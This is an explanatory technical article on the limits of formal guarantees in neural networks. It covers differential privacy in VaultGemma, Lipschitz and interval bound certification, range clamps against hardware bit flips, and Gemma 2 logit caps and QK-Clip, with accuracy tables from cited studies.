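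The guarantee weakens when a secret occurs more than once, because repeated sequences count as separate examples. Google's training mixture could include a document up to seven times. The standard rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies give an ε of 14 and a factor of about 1.2 million. The one-in-a-billion secret could then appear up to 0.12% of the time.

Privacy also makes the model considerably less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A second model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The last two rows of the table give the percentage of claims that were correct. The other rows come from Google's own tests.

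| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

GPT-2 was released in 2019, before any of these science articles existed, yet it did about as well on them as VaultGemma. Gemma 3 had different training data and a newer recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between them. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data and scored about the same as Gemma 3 on both sets of articles, but it is twice VaultGemma's size.

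Privacy reduces performance less in fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the share of correct claims about science was 56.1% without privacy and 53.5% with an ε of 8. On AI topics the figures were 37.7% and 31.6%. The model had scored 32.9% on those topics before fine-tuning, so with an ε of 8 it seems to have learned almost nothing about them.

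They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts. Some of this follows directly from the guarantee, which limits the effect of any single example. But the noise also flattened the private models' predictions, and they made false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn.

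Larger batches help because the code adds the same amount of noise regardless of batch size. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per batch. Google based this choice partly on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which models the trade-off between computing power, privacy and accuracy.

Privacy does not make a model truthful or harmless. If thousands of web pages explain how to make a weapon, a private model can learn the method without violating the guarantee, because its learning does not depend on any single page.

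### Lipschitz bounds

A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K × d. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so three layers with bounds of 2, 5 and 1 have a combined bound of 10. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Training code can cap this factor after every update.

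Such a bound can certify that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. Suppose the bound is 10 and the score for "stop sign" is 2 points above the next-highest score. If someone changes the image by a distance c, the vector of scores moves by at most 10c. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2 × 10c. The answer therefore stays the same for any change smaller than

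2 / (10√2) ≈ 0.14

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) trains networks to satisfy this condition on as many training examples as possible. The certificate covers both random changes and those designed by an attacker, because every layer between the image and the scores has a known bound.

The certificate does not establish that the answer is right. A classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign gets the same certificate. A network that gives every image the same scores is useless, but it has a Lipschitz bound of zero, so no change to the image can alter its output.

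Small networks can meet a tight bound with little loss of accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. For equal gaps between scores, the classifier with the lower bound has a certified radius about 500 times as large. It also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

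Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound because standard attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention, averaged each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, and removed the normalization layers. They then limited the weight matrices after every update. A small model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. The results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were much worse:

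| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No bound (standard model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and use four times as much training text to match the standard model. With a score gap of 2, the certificate would then cover changes of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far smaller than the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

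The bound is this large because it is the product of every layer's worst case. Ten layers with a bound of 4 each have a combined bound of over a million, even if no input triggers the worst case in all ten. The small activations suggest the network is far less sensitive than its bound allows, but Newhouse and colleagues measured them on a single batch of 393,000 tokens, which doesn't guarantee that they stay small on other inputs.

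Even a useful radius would guarantee little about changes to text. A certificate covers small shifts in the vectors that represent tokens, but a user who changes "allow" to "forbid" replaces one vector with another, which is usually a much larger change.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation does the same job with ranges of activations. Given a range for each input, it calculates a range that each activation must lie in. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y + 1, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. Its lowest possible value is 1.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 1, and its highest is 2.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 2. The next layer takes the range 1 to 2 as input, and the calculation repeats layer by layer up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network will answer "stop sign" for every input in the starting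 ranges.

This method derives limits that hold for the whole network and, unlike activation capping, does not change any activation. The limits can be loose because the method ignores how activations depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both equal x, and x lies in an interval of width 0.2, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

### Range limits against hardware faults

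Particle strikes and worn circuits occasionally flip a bit in a running computer, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit format common in language models, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ (Ko, Yeon et al., *RangeGuard*, 2026), while flipping a bit in the fractional part changes a number by at most half its size. The most dangerous faults therefore tend to produce values far outside the normal range, where a clamp can catch them.

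*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a tool called Ranger that does this. Ranger records the largest value in each activation layer on 20% of the training data, then clips anything above that value while the network runs. To test it, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman ran each of eight networks thousands of times, flipping one random bit per run, and counted the wrong outputs. For the two networks that steer cars, an output was wrong if the steering angle was off by more than a threshold. The table averages their results over thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

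| Network | Wrong without limits | Wrong with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Ranger helped less with the Dave model, whose last step magnifies small errors when it converts a number into an angle. Ranger did not reduce any network's accuracy when there were no faults. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) used similar results as evidence in a prototype safety case, with vehicle classification from traffic cameras as the example.

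The clamp guarantees only that the value at that point is back within its range. Experiments are needed to show whether the network tolerates the remaining error. These experiments are a better guide to real use than 60 test prompts are to a language model's behaviour, because faults occur at random, and protecting some bits does not make a particle more likely to hit the others. The measured rate should therefore carry over if real faults resemble the injected ones. Chen and colleagues assumed at most one fault per run and none in memory, and they left the final layer out of the tests.

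An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can search for gaps in the bounds. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that Ranger's limits did not make such attacks less successful.

Language models also need limits in more places. *Global Clipper* (2024) extended the limits to the linear layers inside attention, in transformers that detect objects in images. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a language model, by flipping exponent bits while it solved mathematics problems. Ranger barely helped. Global Clipper reduced wrong answers to 1.25%, and the paper's new method, also called FT2, reduced them to 0.19%. Across seven models and three datasets, FT2 reduced wrong answers by 93% on average.

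FT2 sets its limits from the values recorded while the model generates the first token of an answer and applies them to later tokens, so the first token itself is unprotected. Sun and colleagues judged that faults at that stage matter little, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that faults during the first token, or while the model processes the prompt, do more damage than later ones.

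Limits set in advance can themselves cause errors. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, limits taken from a different dataset reduced the share of correct answers by 1.1% to 1.8%, even without any faults. Random single-bit faults corrupted 0.9% to 3.0% of answers when there was no protection, so badly chosen limits could do about as much harm as the faults.

RangeGuard, which protects numbers stored in memory, has a stronger guarantee. One version divides the possible values into 16 ranges and stores error-correcting information about which range each number is in. If at most two of the eight 32-bit numbers in a block leave their ranges, and the stored information is intact, RangeGuard identifies them and replaces each with a typical value from its correct range. The error is then no larger than the width of the range, even if an attacker chose which bits to flip. This bound doesn't apply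 to the outermost range, which has no upper end.

How well the network performs with these replacements again has to be measured. Protected Llama-3.2-1B kept its accuracy with one bit in a million flipped, while most unprotected runs fell to chance accuracy with only one in a billion flipped. All these methods aim to restore the output that the network would have given without the fault, so they don't correct mistakes that the intact network makes, such as failing to detect a pedestrian.

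### Logit caps and QK-Clip

Some bounds hold for every input and still exclude almost nothing. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) limits its logits, the final token scores, with a smooth curve:

logit ← 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

Every logit is therefore between −30 and 30. With a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a token's probability is lowest when its own logit is −30 and all the others are 30:

e⁻³⁰ / (e⁻³⁰ + 255,999 × e³⁰) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

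So every token has a probability of at least about 3 × 10⁻³². This bound is in the wrong direction for safety, because it means the model can never completely rule out a harmful token. The cap also doesn't stop the model from choosing a harmful token, because one token can still have a probability within about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of 1.

A much lower cap would restrict good and bad answers alike. With a cap of 5, no token could have a probability above about 8%, so the model could not reliably finish a common phrase. For any token to reach 99%, the cap has to be at least about 8.5, which also allows a harmful token to reach 99%.

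Gemma 2 also caps its attention logits at 50. These scores determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Moonshot AI controlled them in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with QK-Clip, which acts on the model's weights instead. According to *Motif 3* (2026), QK-Clip finds attention heads whose largest logit exceeds a threshold after an update and scales down their query and key weights, whose product gives the logit. If the largest logit is 400 and the threshold is 100, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100.

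Developers adopted this bound to keep training stable. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving model, reports sudden jumps in the training loss without QK-Clip and none with it. DriveZero sets the threshold at 1,000, while Motif 3 uses 100 for most of its training and 200 for long texts. Large attention logits are not inherently unsafe. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found values of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary working model.

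QK-Clip is also a looser clamp than Gemma 2's. Motif 3's developers apply it every ten steps, using the largest logit on the training text, so other text could still produce a larger one. QK-Clip doesn't guarantee stable training either. In *Musec* (2026), at the highest learning rate tested, two of three small language models trained with QK-Clip failed to converge, and the third gave a much worse result.
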